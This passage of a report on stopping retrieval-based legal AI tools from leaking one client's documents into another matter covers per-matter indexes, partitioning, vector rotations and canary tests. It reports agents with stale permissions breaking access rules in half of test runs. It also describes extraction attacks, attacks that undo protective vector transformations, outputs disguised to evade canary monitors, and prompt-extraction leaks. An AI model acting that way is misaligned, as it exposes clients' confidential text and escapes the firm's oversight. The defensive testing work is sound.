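A firm can also create a new index whenever it opens a matter. The software checks that the lawyer is allowed to work on the matter, then opens the matter's index and searches all of it. A query can't return another matter's text unless the software opens the wrong index or someone has put a document in the wrong one. BM25 scores depend only on the matter's own documents, which prevents the leak through word counts.

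Many of these indexes would need no links between vectors, because they would be small enough to search by comparing the query with every vector. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, found that this exhaustive comparison was faster than HNSW, which follows such links, for groups smaller than about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors.

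In Arceo and Narsing's test of near-identical tenants, the right chunk always came first, both with a separate index for each tenant and with a filter on a shared one. But only 20% of the first five results were relevant with separate indexes, compared with 43% with the filter. This is probably because the filter returned shorter lists. One right chunk out of five is 20%, while one out of two or three is about 43%. If so, the filter's higher score doesn't mean that it found more relevant chunks.

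*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists duplication and the merging of results among the drawbacks of separation. A master agreement that governs six of a client's matters would need six copies, and someone would have to update them all after an amendment. Searching across a thousand matters would take a thousand searches, and the software would have to merge the results. The book's example system filters during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and stores the most restricted documents separately. For a law firm, that could mean separate indexes for matters behind ethical walls and a filtered shared index for everything else.

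### Partitions for groups with the same permissions

A firm can choose a middle option between one shared index and hundreds of separate ones by dividing its collection into partitions for groups of people with similar access. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) lets an administrator set a limit on extra storage, then searches for the fastest division within that limit.

HoneyBee starts with all documents in one partition. It repeatedly splits the largest partition by moving out one user group's documents, choosing the group that saves the most search time per unit of added storage. Documents that several groups can read may be stored in more than one partition. A routing table records which partitions each user needs. For each question, the software searches those partitions, filters the results where a partition also contains documents the user can't read, and merges what remains.

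The test of HoneyBee used a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. It compared HoneyBee with PostgreSQL's row-level security, which checked permissions after the search. All systems had to reach a recall of 0.95. HoneyBee answered up to six times as fast with 1.4 times the storage when the roles formed a company-like hierarchy, but only 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the storage when permissions were random.

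A separate partition for each role took 3.5 to 7 times the original storage, and one for each combination of roles took up to 408 times. Separate indexes for a law firm's matters would need much less extra storage, because each document usually belongs to one matter, whereas many roles in the test could read the same document.

Han and colleagues divide the data more finely. Their software first sorts documents into blocks by the exact set of roles that can read them. It can then copy a block into another partition, which uses more storage but adds no forbidden documents, or merge two blocks, which saves storage but may put forbidden documents in a group's partition. Searching a mixed partition takes more work. By their model of search effort, if a group can read only 200 of the 50,000 chunks in a partition, the search must consider 250 times as many candidates as it would without the forbidden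 ones.

To limit that overhead, the software searches the unmixed partitions first. Suppose the fifth-best chunk found there has a similarity of 0.80. The software then briefly searches a mixed partition and continues only if the results there could still exceed 0.80.

On three collections of between 212,000 and 2 million items, the more thorough version of this method was on average 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. The default set-up allowed 10% extra storage, while HoneyBee's own best result used 40%. When questions resembled documents that the user could not read, the new method found at least 99% of the right results, compared with 90% to 93% for HoneyBee and a filtered shared index, and less than 40% for ACORN-1.

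That last condition would be common in a law firm, where a lawyer's question often resembles clauses in other clients' contracts. But the permissions in these tests were artificial, and the recall figures come from image data. The results show that shared partitions can be efficient, but not that a firm with mostly separate matters needs such a complicated design. Mixed partitions also make retrieval depend on a working filter again.

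### Secret transformations of the vectors

Another approach builds the access rule into the vectors. The server assigns each policy a secret rotation and applies it to every vector under that policy. Here, each matter could have its own policy. When an authorised user asks a question, the server applies the same rotation to the question's vector. Rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the search ranks the matter's own chunks as before.

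For example, a question at 0 degrees and a clause at 30 degrees have a similarity of 0.87. If the server rotates both by 100 degrees, the similarity is still 0.87. If the clause belongs to another matter and the server rotates it by 200 degrees instead, the angle between them becomes 130 degrees and the similarity −0.64. With random rotations in hundreds of dimensions, similarities between different matters are usually close to zero.

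Some versions also add a marker of length M to each vector, pointing in a different direction for each policy. For a question q and a chunk d under the same policy, the similarity becomes:

(q · d + M²) / (1 + M²)

Under different policies, the score is at most 1 / (1 + M²). Every permitted chunk ranks above every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2. For example, if M² is 3, permitted chunks score between 0.5 and 1, and forbidden chunks score at most 0.25.

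This guarantee covers only the order of the results. If a matter has three chunks and the search returns ten, the remaining seven come from other matters unless the software sets a minimum score.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published protection methods and a combination of two of them. They used nine policies with 400 medical documents each, so no search ran out of permitted text. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document. With any of the methods, no query did, and searches found as many of the relevant documents as when a filter removed forbidden ones first.

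The methods did not keep the vectors confidential. An attacker with 200 to 400 matching pairs of original and transformed vectors could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top-ten results, because a policy uses the same transformation for every vector and each pair reveals more about it. Once the attacker has the original embeddings, they can use the inversion attacks described earlier. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge questions that the database would accept under a policy they had no access to.

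Getting these pairs would normally require help from the company hosting the database, so Nouyep and colleagues present this as a test of what protection remains after a partial leak. They also found that the host could group the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly without any pairs, because vectors under one policy share a recognisable pattern. For a law firm, this grouping could reveal how large each matter is.

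The methods therefore separate matters during normal searches, but they don't make it safe to give the vectors to a host the firm doesn't trust. If the firm sets up an ethical wall, the server only has to stop transforming the barred lawyer's questions. A firm that suspects a leak of matching pairs would have to choose a new secret and transform all the matter's vectors again.

### When an ethical wall goes up mid-matter

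A firm can put up an ethical wall long after a lawyer has started work, for instance when a new client turns out to be an old client's opponent. How quickly the wall takes effect depends partly on what the system stores with each chunk. If every chunk lists the people who may read it, barring one lawyer from a matter of 10,000 chunks takes 10,000 changes. If each chunk has only its matter number, and a separate list shows who may open the matter, it takes one change.

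Separate indexes and shared partitions also rely on such a list, in the form of a routing table. When someone loses access in HoneyBee, the software updates that table and leaves the documents where they are. Removing access is harder when a wall splits a group that shares a partition. If five lawyers share a partition for Matters A and B and one of them may no longer see B, the software must either filter out B's chunks for that lawyer or move them elsewhere.

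Copies of the permissions can also be out of date. A search tool often takes its permissions from the document management system, and a tool that synchronises them only at night would not apply a wall added during the day until that night. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested AI agents whose permissions changed while they worked. Agents that acted on a saved copy of the rules broke the current rules in 120 of 240 runs. When the system reread the rules before acting, they broke them in one run.

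Restoring a backup can also undo a wall. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on removing planted documents, points out that hiding a vector from searches doesn't erase it. Snapshots and exported copies may still contain it, and restoring one can make it visible again unless the system keeps a record of what it had hidden. A firm that restores an older index therefore needs to apply its current walls before anyone searches it. It must also remove from saved conversations any passages that the barred lawyer has already retrieved.

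### What the limit depends on

All of these designs rely on correct matter labels. If 1% of 50,000 chunks are mislabeled, each of those 500 chunks can leak into the wrong matter and will be missing from the right one. Keeping a separate index for each matter does not prevent this, because a mislabeled document is stored in the wrong index.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, reports that protections for searches that follow a knowledge graph weakened when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly wrong. It gives no comparable figure for law firms' files. Errors there are unlikely to be random, because people probably confuse matters for the same client, or companies with similar names, more often than they confuse unrelated matters or companies.

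Arceo and Narsing assume that a document's label never changes after the system takes it in. Fixed labels stop an attacker from relabelling documents, but they would also stop a firm from correcting a mistake. A firm needs a way to move a misfiled document and a record of who moved it and which searches had already returned it.

The system must also identify the user and the matter. It is safest to take the matter from the file the lawyer has open, since the question may not identify it. The same survey cites a study in which the recall of enterprise confidentiality filters fell to 74.35% when users left project names out of their questions. An AI agent needs the same restriction as the lawyer it works for, even if its own account can open more files.

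Finally, the filter has to run on every query. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) calculates that if n tools each read from m tables of client data, programmers could forget the filter in about n × m places, or 80 for ten tools and eight tables. A query with no filter returns extra results without an error message. The paper recommends putting the rule in the database, so that the application's account has no permission to read the unfiltered tables. A query without the filter then fails with an error.

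Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search: A Unified Data Layer for Production RAG Systems*, simulated a faulty filter in an application and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries. When the database enforced the filter instead, there were no leaks. The bug was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often real filters fail, but the comparison supports filtering in the database.

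An access rule in the database can still filter after the search, as row-level security did in the HoneyBee tests. Such a rule would prevent a leak of another client's clause if a programmer forgot to add a filter, but it could still leave a clause from the lawyer's own matter out of the results.

### What remains inside and outside the matter

Limiting retrieval to one matter excludes similar contracts that belong to other clients, but the matter's own file can still contain text planted by an opponent and similar documents, such as the 362 non-disclosure agreements. Both still need the safeguards described earlier.

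Controlling law is usually outside the matter's files. A search limited to the software buyer's file would find the California decision about barbecue sauce only if someone had saved a copy there. The tool therefore needs a separate index of statutes and court decisions that every lawyer may search.

The software can search both indexes for each question and reserve places in the results for each index, for example five chunks from the file and five from public authority. If it merged the results by score alone, hundreds of opinions about liability caps could displace the one clause that states the client's cap. The question may be confidential, so a tool that sends it to an outside research service should first remove names and amounts of money that the legal point doesn't require.

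### Searching across matters on purpose

Strictly limiting retrieval to one matter conflicts with one of the main reasons firms buy these tools, which is to reuse what their lawyers have learned. A lawyer negotiating an indemnity cap, for example, wants to know what the firm obtained in similar deals. That information is in other matters, and professional rules often allow colleagues to share it within the firm.

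*LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a fictional law firm that Harvey built to test this kind of work. The firm has 266 matters for 46 clients, with 9,288 files and 108 million tokens. The 250 tasks include finding precedents, identifying industry trends and working out a client's preferences. Each task runs against the entire file system, often with no obvious keywords to search for.

The two models Harvey tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, met only about half of the grading criteria and took five minutes or more per task. They mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but stopped searching too soon. Neither model produced a complete answer on the tasks that required the longest lists of facts. Harvey sells tools for this work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is hard, but it has published the data for others to check.

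In a real firm, ethical walls would make complete answers even harder to get. Suppose a lawyer asks what share of the price buyers usually leave in escrow, and 40 past deals are relevant. If walls hide ten of them, the lawyer gets an average of the other 30. The software can't report that ten are missing without revealing that they exist. It could label every such answer as covering only the matters available to that lawyer, whether or not anything is missing.

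Searches across matters also suit a different design from searches within one. If a lawyer may read 95% of the collection, filtering after the search removes few results, since about 24 of 25 candidates would be permitted on average. Han and colleagues also found that the better design depends on how much the user may read, and they send a query to a filtered shared index when that share is above 80% of the data. A firm could therefore use exact search within each matter for client work and a filtered shared index for research into past work, with the lawyer explicitly choosing between them.

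A more cautious firm could build a separate collection of precedents from closed matters, with clients' names and confidential terms removed. This would help a lawyer who wants a well-drafted clause. It would be less useful for questions about escrow percentages or the length of non-compete clauses, because the firm would often have to remove the details that answer them.

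## How do canary tests find these failures, and what do they miss?

A missing filter or a misfiled document rarely causes an error message, so a firm has to test for these failures. One way is to plant a canary, which is a recognisable piece of text. If it appears in the wrong place, a boundary has failed.

An output canary is a random string that software adds to the text a language model receives. If the string turns up in an answer, the model has copied that text. A retrieval canary is a realistic document that a tester plants in one matter and tries to find from another. If the search returns it, the barrier between the two matters has failed, even if the document never appears in the answer.

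### Why a random string is a poor retrieval test

Suppose a tester puts a page containing only 64 random characters into Matter B, then asks from Matter A, "What is the cap on the supplier's indemnity?" The page has nothing to do with indemnities, so its embedding is far from the question's. If B's real indemnity clause has a similarity score of 0.86, the random page might score 0.2, with thousands of ordinary clauses in between. Even with no filter between the matters, the search won't return the page, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the matters are separated.

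Searching for the random string should bring up the page, because the query and the page have almost the same text. This checks whether the filter runs on that query. But lawyers don't send such queries, and an agent that rewords questions before searching may leave the string out. A retrieval canary should therefore cover something people ask about.

The test of shared agent memory by Margalit and colleagues comes closest to this design. Each of their secrets was a distinct piece of ordinary prose with a unique token in its metadata. A token stored there identifies the document without changing its embedding, if the software embeds only the text. They searched for each secret using its own prose, which gave the search the best chance of finding it.

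They also counted misses, meaning searches that failed to return a secret to an agent entitled to see it, and found 4 out of 28. A leak test needs this count because a broken index that returns no results would also show no leaks.

### Random strings in retrieved text

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses output canaries to stop people from copying a document collection through a chatbot. An attacker sends hundreds of prompts, each designed to make the model repeat retrieved passages, and gradually reassembles the collection. Comparing answers with the retrieved text doesn't reliably expose this, because a legitimate answer also draws on that text.

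CanaryRAG adds random strings to each chunk after the search and before the model receives it. The model then runs twice. In one run, the normal path, it answers the user's question, and the answer should contain none of the random strings. The software checks each short stretch of the answer before releasing it and stops if it finds one of the strings.

An attacker who knows about the strings can tell the model to leave them out or to write everything backwards. To catch this, the parallel path sends the model the same question and chunks, wrapped in an instruction to reproduce the strings. With a harmless question, the model should reproduce nearly all of them. If it doesn't, something in the user's prompt is probably suppressing or disguising them, and the system raises an alarm.

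Xie and colleagues tested three collections of 500 chunks against two published attacks, allowing up to 1,500 attempts per attack. The table shows the percentage of chunks the attacker recovered.

| Collection | Attack | No defence | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Pirates | 97.4 | 1.6 |
| Medical advice | RAG-Thief | 73.4 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | Pirates | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia | RAG-Thief | 49.6 | 8.8 |
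| Biomedical questions | Pirates | 71.0 | 0.4 |
| Biomedical questions | RAG-Thief | 63.4 | 0.2 |

These figures assume that the system never blocks the attacker, so a system that suspended the account after the first alarm should do better. When attackers who knew about the strings disguised the output, detection was 23.4% with the normal path alone and 95.6% with the parallel path added. Ordinary questions set off false alarms at most 0.15% of the time. Running the model twice used 1.9 times as much computation, but users waited hardly any longer.

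CanaryRAG detects copying but has no information about who may read a chunk. Suppose the search retrieves B's clause for a lawyer on Matter A and the model answers "$5 million". The answer contains no random string, and the parallel path reproduces the strings as it should. Both checks pass, although the lawyer has received another client's figure. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction and don't protect individual facts.

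Lawyers also have good reasons to want a clause copied word for word. Xie and colleagues assume that exact quotation mostly concerns public texts such as statutes, which isn't true of a firm's contract work. Their false-alarm tests used medical and encyclopedia questions, so the results don't show how often a request to quote a private contract would stop the answer.

### Canary checks that found nothing

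A canary check can fail without anyone noticing, because a broken check gives the same result as a working check on a system that doesn't leak. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) found this problem in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting attacks on language models.

Vigil and Rebuff both put a random string, called a canary, at the start of the system instructions, the hidden text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. If a user tricks the model into revealing those instructions, the canary should appear in the answer. Gakh and Bahsi wrote 11,000 prompts in 11 styles and confirmed that they made GPT-3.5 reveal its instructions. With default settings, Vigil's canary check detected none of these leaks. Rebuff's detected at most about 1% in any style.

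The model was repeating its instructions without the string. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that it didn't treat the string as part of the instructions, perhaps because Vigil encloses the string in punctuation that makes it look like a code comment. Moving the string to the middle of the instructions didn't help Vigil and barely helped Rebuff.

It helped to add a sentence that described the string as a secret and told the model to include it only when someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's check then caught between 41% and 94% of the leaks, depending on the style, with an average of 72%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may handle such strings differently. Even so, before relying on a canary check, a firm should cause a leak on purpose and confirm that the check detects it.

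*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared different canaries and ways of asking for them. It studied models that copy the pattern of private examples in the prompt, such as labelled sentences. In each run, software added a canary example with a probability of one half, and a tester had to work out from the output alone whether it was there. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and indicates no leak, while 100% means the output always reveals whether the canary was there.

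The canaries were a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, a series of 16 rare word fragments, and a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west." The queries also took three forms:

- The tester gave the model the canary text and asked for its label, as though it were an ordinary example.
- The tester asked for one label if that exact text was in the prompt and another if it wasn't.
- The tester asked whether the prompt contained anything that looked out of place, without quoting the canary.

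The hexadecimal string worked most consistently when the tester asked for its label. This method still revealed the canary when GPT-5 checked every answer for private text, although that check stopped a cruder attack that asked the model to print all its examples. The leaking answer was only a label, so it contained nothing suspicious for GPT-5 to detect. Searching answers for the canary's exact text would miss this kind of leak too.

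The same method did poorly on small models. Even with the privacy noise turned off, the tester's accuracy was about 50% with Llama 3.1 8B and 61% with Qwen2.5 7B. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the models' weaker ability to follow instructions. A result near 50% therefore doesn't show that a system is safe, because the test may have been too hard for the model. When a canary was present, it was already in the prompt, so these experiments don't test whether a search would find it.

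### A proposed test for two walled matters

None of these papers describes a canary test for a law firm. The design proposed below draws on their methods and on the failures found in shared search systems.

The firm opens two test matters, A and B, through the same process it uses for real ones, and puts an ethical wall between them. It then files a short software contract in each. The indemnity clauses are almost identical, but the cap is $3,418,260 in A and $7,652,940 in B. Without a filter, a question about the cap should return both clauses. The unusual amounts make a leak easy to recognise, and a model is very unlikely to guess them.

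Some software removes near-duplicates before indexing. In a separate experiment, the service that Margalit and colleagues tested rejected 206 of 400 statements as near-duplicates, including some that contradicted an earlier statement. If a firm's software discarded one of the twin clauses, the test would find no leaks because that clause would be missing from the index. Before the leak test begins, a user cleared for each matter should therefore confirm that a search returns that matter's clause.

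The firm also needs four test accounts: one cleared for A, one for B, one for both and one for neither. The account cleared for both should receive only A's clause while working on A. Each account should have the same restrictions as a real lawyer's, because an administrator's key would make the results hard to interpret, as it did in the search test by Margalit and colleagues. Arceo and Narsing checked a similar grid of 48 access decisions and found all of them correct.

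The tester then asks for the other matter's clause from each account, sometimes in the clause's own words, as in the shared-memory test, and sometimes with questions a lawyer might type. An AI agent working for the same user should run the same probes. The tester should also request the document by its identifier, return to an old conversation after losing access, and ask an identical question from A just after someone has asked it from B. The last probe checks whether a cache returns B's answer.

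The software should record which chunks the database returned, which chunks reached the model and what the answer contained. If B's clause reached the model but not the answer, the search leaked, though a reader of the answer could not tell. If B's figure is in the answer but B's clause was not among the retrieved chunks, the figure probably came from a cache, a saved conversation or the agent's memory. If the database returned a forbidden chunk and a later filter removed it, only that filter prevented a leak to the model.

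These records should contain chunk identifiers instead of text wherever possible. Otherwise, a test that finds a leak between real matters would copy the leaked text into a log, where more people might read it.

Testers can also use Choi and colleagues' idea of leaving the canary out of half the runs. If B's $7,652,940 still appears after they remove the contract from the index, another part of the system has kept a copy.

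### Leakage rate and unauthorised chunk rate

Two simple measures summarise the results:

leakage rate = probes that return at least one forbidden chunk / all probes

unauthorised chunk rate = forbidden chunks returned / all chunks returned

In this invented example, an account cleared only for Matter A sends four probes, and each search returns five chunks.

| Probe | Chunks returned | Forbidden chunks | Leak? |
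|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about the cap | 5 | 0 | No |
| Wording of B's clause | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Question about termination | 5 | 0 | No |
| Agent's question about the cap | 5 | 1 | Yes |

Two of the four probes leaked, so the leakage rate is 50%. Five of the 20 chunks were forbidden, so the unauthorised chunk rate is 25%.

The leakage rate matters more for confidentiality because a single chunk can reveal a client's secret. The unauthorised chunk rate can help find the cause. Many forbidden chunks in one result suggest that a filter didn't run, while a single one is more likely to come from a misfiled document. Both rates depend on k, the number of chunks returned, so a firm should use the same k each time it runs the tests. Returning ten chunks instead of five gives each probe more chances to leak.

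Nouyep and colleagues used the same two measures, but called the leakage rate the query violation rate. They divided the documents equally among nine access policies, so choosing chunks at random would have given an unauthorised chunk rate of about 89%. Without protection, retrieval by similarity gave about 86%, so it did almost nothing to keep users within their own policy.

Published figures with the same name may measure different things. Arceo and Narsing count a leak when the search returns a forbidden chunk. In *Burn-After-Use*, Zhang and colleagues also report a "cross-tenant leakage rate", but count a leak only when the answer reveals another tenant's information. If a system retrieves B's clause but leaves it out of the answer, only the retrieval measure would count a leak. That makes it the safer choice for a law firm.

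### How many probes are enough?

Even a run with no leaks leaves some uncertainty. If the true leakage rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 probes, the bound is about 1%, meaning that if the true leak rate were 1% or higher, a run would find no leaks at most about 5% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes. The table applies the formula to some of the published tests that found no leaks.

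| Test | Probes without a leak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues, repaired direct fetching | 36 | 8.0% |
| Arceo and Narsing, prompt injection | 90 | 3.3% |
| Arceo and Narsing, cross-tenant queries | 300 | 1.0% |
| Nouyep and colleagues, transformed vectors | 360 | 0.8% |
| A larger test | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Margalit and colleagues report slightly wider bounds because they use a different formula. They saw no leaks in 80 attempts between groups and give an upper bound of 4.6%, compared with 3.7% from the formula above.

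A test of ordinary size can easily miss a rare fault. In the simulation by Budigi and Sirigiri, a faulty application filter leaked on 0.2% of queries. A test of 300 independent probes would miss a fault that rare about 55% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,500 probes.

The calculation also assumes that a leak would always show up. Suppose the tester turns off the filter in a copy of the system, and the canary appears in only 60% of searches. The 300 probes then count as about 180, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. This is another reason to cause a leak on purpose before the real test.

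Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Asking 300 versions of one question across one wall mostly tests the same setting 300 times. If a firm has 1,000 walls and five are set up wrongly, a tester who sends 300 probes across one randomly chosen wall has a 0.5% chance of testing a faulty one. Sending one probe across each of 300 different walls, also chosen at random, raises the chance of testing at least one faulty wall to about 83%.

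Two test matters can't reveal errors in the walls around real matters. To check those walls, the firm could choose a known document behind each one and search for it from an account with the permissions of a lawyer the wall excludes. The software would record only whether the document's identifier appeared in the results. This test needs no planted text, and the tester doesn't have to read the client's document.

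### Similar parties, binding cases and planted text

The same approach can test for the other failures, but these tests are also proposals, since the sources describe none for a law firm. Each failure needs its own measure because none of them breaks an access rule.

To test for entity confusion, the tester files two agreements in one test matter, one with Northgate Systems Ltd and one with Northgate Services Ltd. Their clauses are identical except for the notice periods, which are 17 and 43 days. The tester then asks for each company's notice period. The pair passes only if both answers are right, because a search that ignored the names and always ranked the same clause first would still get one right. Other pairs could use a company's former and current names, or a parent and subsidiary with unrelated names. The tester can also measure document-level retrieval mismatch on these questions.

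To test for missed authority, the firm should use real decisions that experienced lawyers already know to be controlling, because a fictional decision in a case-law index could end up in a court filing. Each test question should give the facts, the court and the date without using the decision's name or distinctive wording. For example, if a question describes a supplier who deliberately copied a customer's software and specifies a California court, the system should return the barbecue-sauce decision. If the question specifies a New York court instead, the system should not present that decision as binding.

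This test measures the share of expected decisions that the search fails to return. Even if the search finds all of 20 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on that share is about 14%, assuming the 20 are a fair sample of the questions lawyers ask. They may well not be, because lawyers are most likely to think of famous cases, which are also easier to find. The list should include recent decisions, decisions that overruled earlier ones, and cases from several fields. It should also change regularly, since a vendor that knows the questions could tune its product to answer them.

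To test for planted text, the tester uploads a harmless document to a test matter by the route an outsider's document would normally take, such as an unsigned "amendment" that raises the cap to $9,184,370. The tester then checks whether the search returns the amendment, whether it displaces the signed contract, and whether the answer warns that nobody has signed it. The tester could also upload a document that answers many common questions in general terms, to see whether a hub scan flags it.

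A document written by a person is a much weaker attack than one that software has optimised against a particular embedding model, so passing this test is little evidence that the system would resist a skilled attacker. Failing it is more informative, because it means an outsider could mislead the system without any technical skill.

### What a pass does not show

A canary test covers only the routes the tester tried. The shared-memory service and the separate systems in *Burn-After-Use* both kept data apart on some routes and leaked it on others.

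*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that connect language models to outside tools, lists several other routes. A program may reuse one conversation's context for another user, keep login details in a shared cache, or fail to clear its memory between requests. A test that only sends search queries would miss most of these. The firm should list every way text can reach a model or a user, then mark which ones the test covered.

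A check that looks for exact text in the answer can miss a paraphrased leak. A model might give B's cap as "about $7.65 million", or write only that another supplier accepted more than twice as much. Checking which chunks reached the model catches both leaks if the text came through the search. If it came from a cache or an agent's memory, there may be no list of chunks to check. A person or a second language model would then have to compare the answer with the canary's facts, and either could make mistakes.

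Even if searches keep client matters completely separate, the stored data may not be confidential, as the attacks on secretly transformed vectors showed. A canary test run through the search tool doesn't check what someone could learn by copying the vectors.

A pass also applies only to the permissions in force when the test was run. If the firm puts up a new wall on Tuesday, Monday's results don't show that the wall works.

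### When to repeat the test

The full test should run again after any change that could affect what a search returns, such as a new embedding model, a rebuilt or restored index, a vendor update, or a new tool for an agent. A new ethical wall needs its own probes as soon as it is in place. After a repair, the tester should check both that the leak has stopped and that permitted access still works, as Margalit and colleagues did when they retested direct fetching.

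A small automatic run between full tests can catch serious faults quickly, but it can't replace the full test because it is slow to detect rare faults. If a fault makes one query in five leak, ten independent probes a day have an 89% chance of detecting it on the first day. For a fault that affects 0.2% of queries, the daily chance is about 2%, and detection takes 50 days on average.

### Keeping test documents out of client work

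A canary realistic enough to make a good test could also mislead a lawyer. If a fictional clause leaked into a real matter, someone might quote its $7,652,940 cap to a client. If the tester had filed a canary in a real matter, the firm might later hand it to the client's new lawyers or produce it in litigation. Canaries should go only into test matters with fictional clients, and lawyers should not have access to them in daily work.

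A "TEST" label makes the document safer. It is better placed in the document management system, where a person who opens the file will see it, because a label in the text would change the embedding and might lead the model to ignore the clause. The tester should check that the software doesn't copy the label into each chunk before embedding, as some systems do with document names and summaries.

The firm can also keep a list of the unusual amounts and names and scan outgoing emails, briefs and contracts for exact matches. The scan would miss a rounded figure, but it would catch a clause pasted unchanged.

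After the test, someone has to remove the canaries from the index, caches, saved conversations and agents' memories. The firm should keep the list of identifiers and repeat the removal whenever it restores a backup.
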